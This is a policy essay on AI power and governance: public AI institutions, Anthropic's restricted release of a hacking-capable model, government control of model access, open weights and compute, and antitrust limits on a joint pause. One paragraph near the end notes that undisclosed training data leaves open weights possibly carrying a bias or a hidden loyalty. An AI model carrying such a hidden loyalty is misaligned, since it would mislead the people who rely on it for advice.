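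Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full network $50 billion to $75 billion over five. Even the full network would spend at most $15 billion a year, less than a third of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The libraries could offer people an alternative to a company's chatbot, with checkable sources, but they could not stop a developer with far stronger models. Stanger's evidence from Taiwan, where 447 citizens chosen by lottery helped shape a law on online fraud, is about writing rules for technology companies, not running AI.

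A Swiss consortium has already used public supercomputers to train a national model and released its weights, data and training code, Mozilla reports. Researchers can examine such a model much more thoroughly than an ordinary open-weight one.

### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking, and gave it to only about 50 vetted partners. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything as good. Britain's AI Security Institute has urged organisations with early access to act before such abilities become available without the same safeguards.

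The time for repairs is short. By the institute's measurements, open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months (The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Imitators may need longer than usual to match Mythos Preview because it was a large advance.

Restricted release also gives someone the power to choose who is protected. Stanger accepts that Anthropic may have acted responsibly, but objects that one company made the choice without any public process. The government then took over some of that power. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July the administration began to dictate which organisations could use new frontier models, although a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Publishing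 the criteria for choosing partners and setting an end date for the restriction would make favouritism harder, whether a company or the government makes the choice.

The government's testing programme covers the most capable closed American models but exempts American open-weight ones, at least at first (Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026)). It would make more sense to test open-weight models first, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if testers discover a danger late but cannot recall weights once they are public. Limiting only closed models may also drive users to open ones. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported that businesses were already showing more interest in them.

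### Does access to a model spread power?

Anyone may download the best open-weight models, but few people could run them. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Tunguz). The new laptops Stanger describes can run a model with 120 billion, less than a twentieth as many. Most users would have to rent more powerful computers, often from one of the five companies that own most of them.

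Customers would still gain something from open weights, because any cloud company can host the same model and customers can switch hosts. This reduces the market power of the model's developer, but does much less to reduce the power of whoever owns the chips. Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model, makes money by renting out computers and may welcome more models that need them.

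An organisation with more computing capacity can also do more with the same model. At the end of 2025, a campaign group that rented eight H100 chips would have had less than one 200,000th of the computing capacity OpenAI used. OpenAI could have run far more copies at once to write software, study opponents or answer voters. Developers may also keep their best models to themselves. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open-weight model that matches it three months after release is six months behind the company.

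Open weights are better protection against being cut off or misled. Anthropic's customers lost two models overnight in June, but no company or government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. A legislator could also ask an open-weight model and a company's chatbot the same question, which would make it harder for the company to bias its advice unnoticed. This check is less reliable if the open-weight model is itself biased. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders cannot easily rule out a bias or a hidden loyalty in those models.

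### Can companies lawfully agree to slow down?

Several companies could keep the benefits of competition and avoid the worst of a race if they agreed to pause together when a model proved dangerous. American competition law may forbid such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might put a joint pause in that category.

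Safety may not be a legal defence for AI companies that agree to a pause. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction, and the Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A judge might treat AI differently because its dangers could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company that misjudged how a court would rule could owe three times the damage it caused, and states could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

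The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement, so the law doesn't prevent a decision like Anthropic's delay in training its next model. A contract among competitors to pause together carries the most risk. Felstead thinks companies would face less risk if each separately hired the same auditor and used the auditor's tests to decide when to pause. But the inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

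Legal uncertainty may already discourage smaller forms of cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released models. One suggestion, noted by the International Center for Law & Economics, is that antitrust concerns may prevent joint work on unreleased ones. In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance for competitors who work together. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to explicitly protect cooperation on AI safety. Guidance would make it easier to share test results, but it would not bind courts or states.

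Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a defined danger threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law, even if it would restrict competition. A law is also more democratic than a private pause, which would let a few executives decide how fast a technology develops. They could also use a private pause to protect their prices or keep newcomers out.

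Neither a law nor a private agreement would slow developers outside its reach. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind American models. If American companies stopped for longer than that and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the Chinese developers would overtake them. The American lead might last somewhat longer, though, because developers who rely on copying American models would have nothing new to copy.
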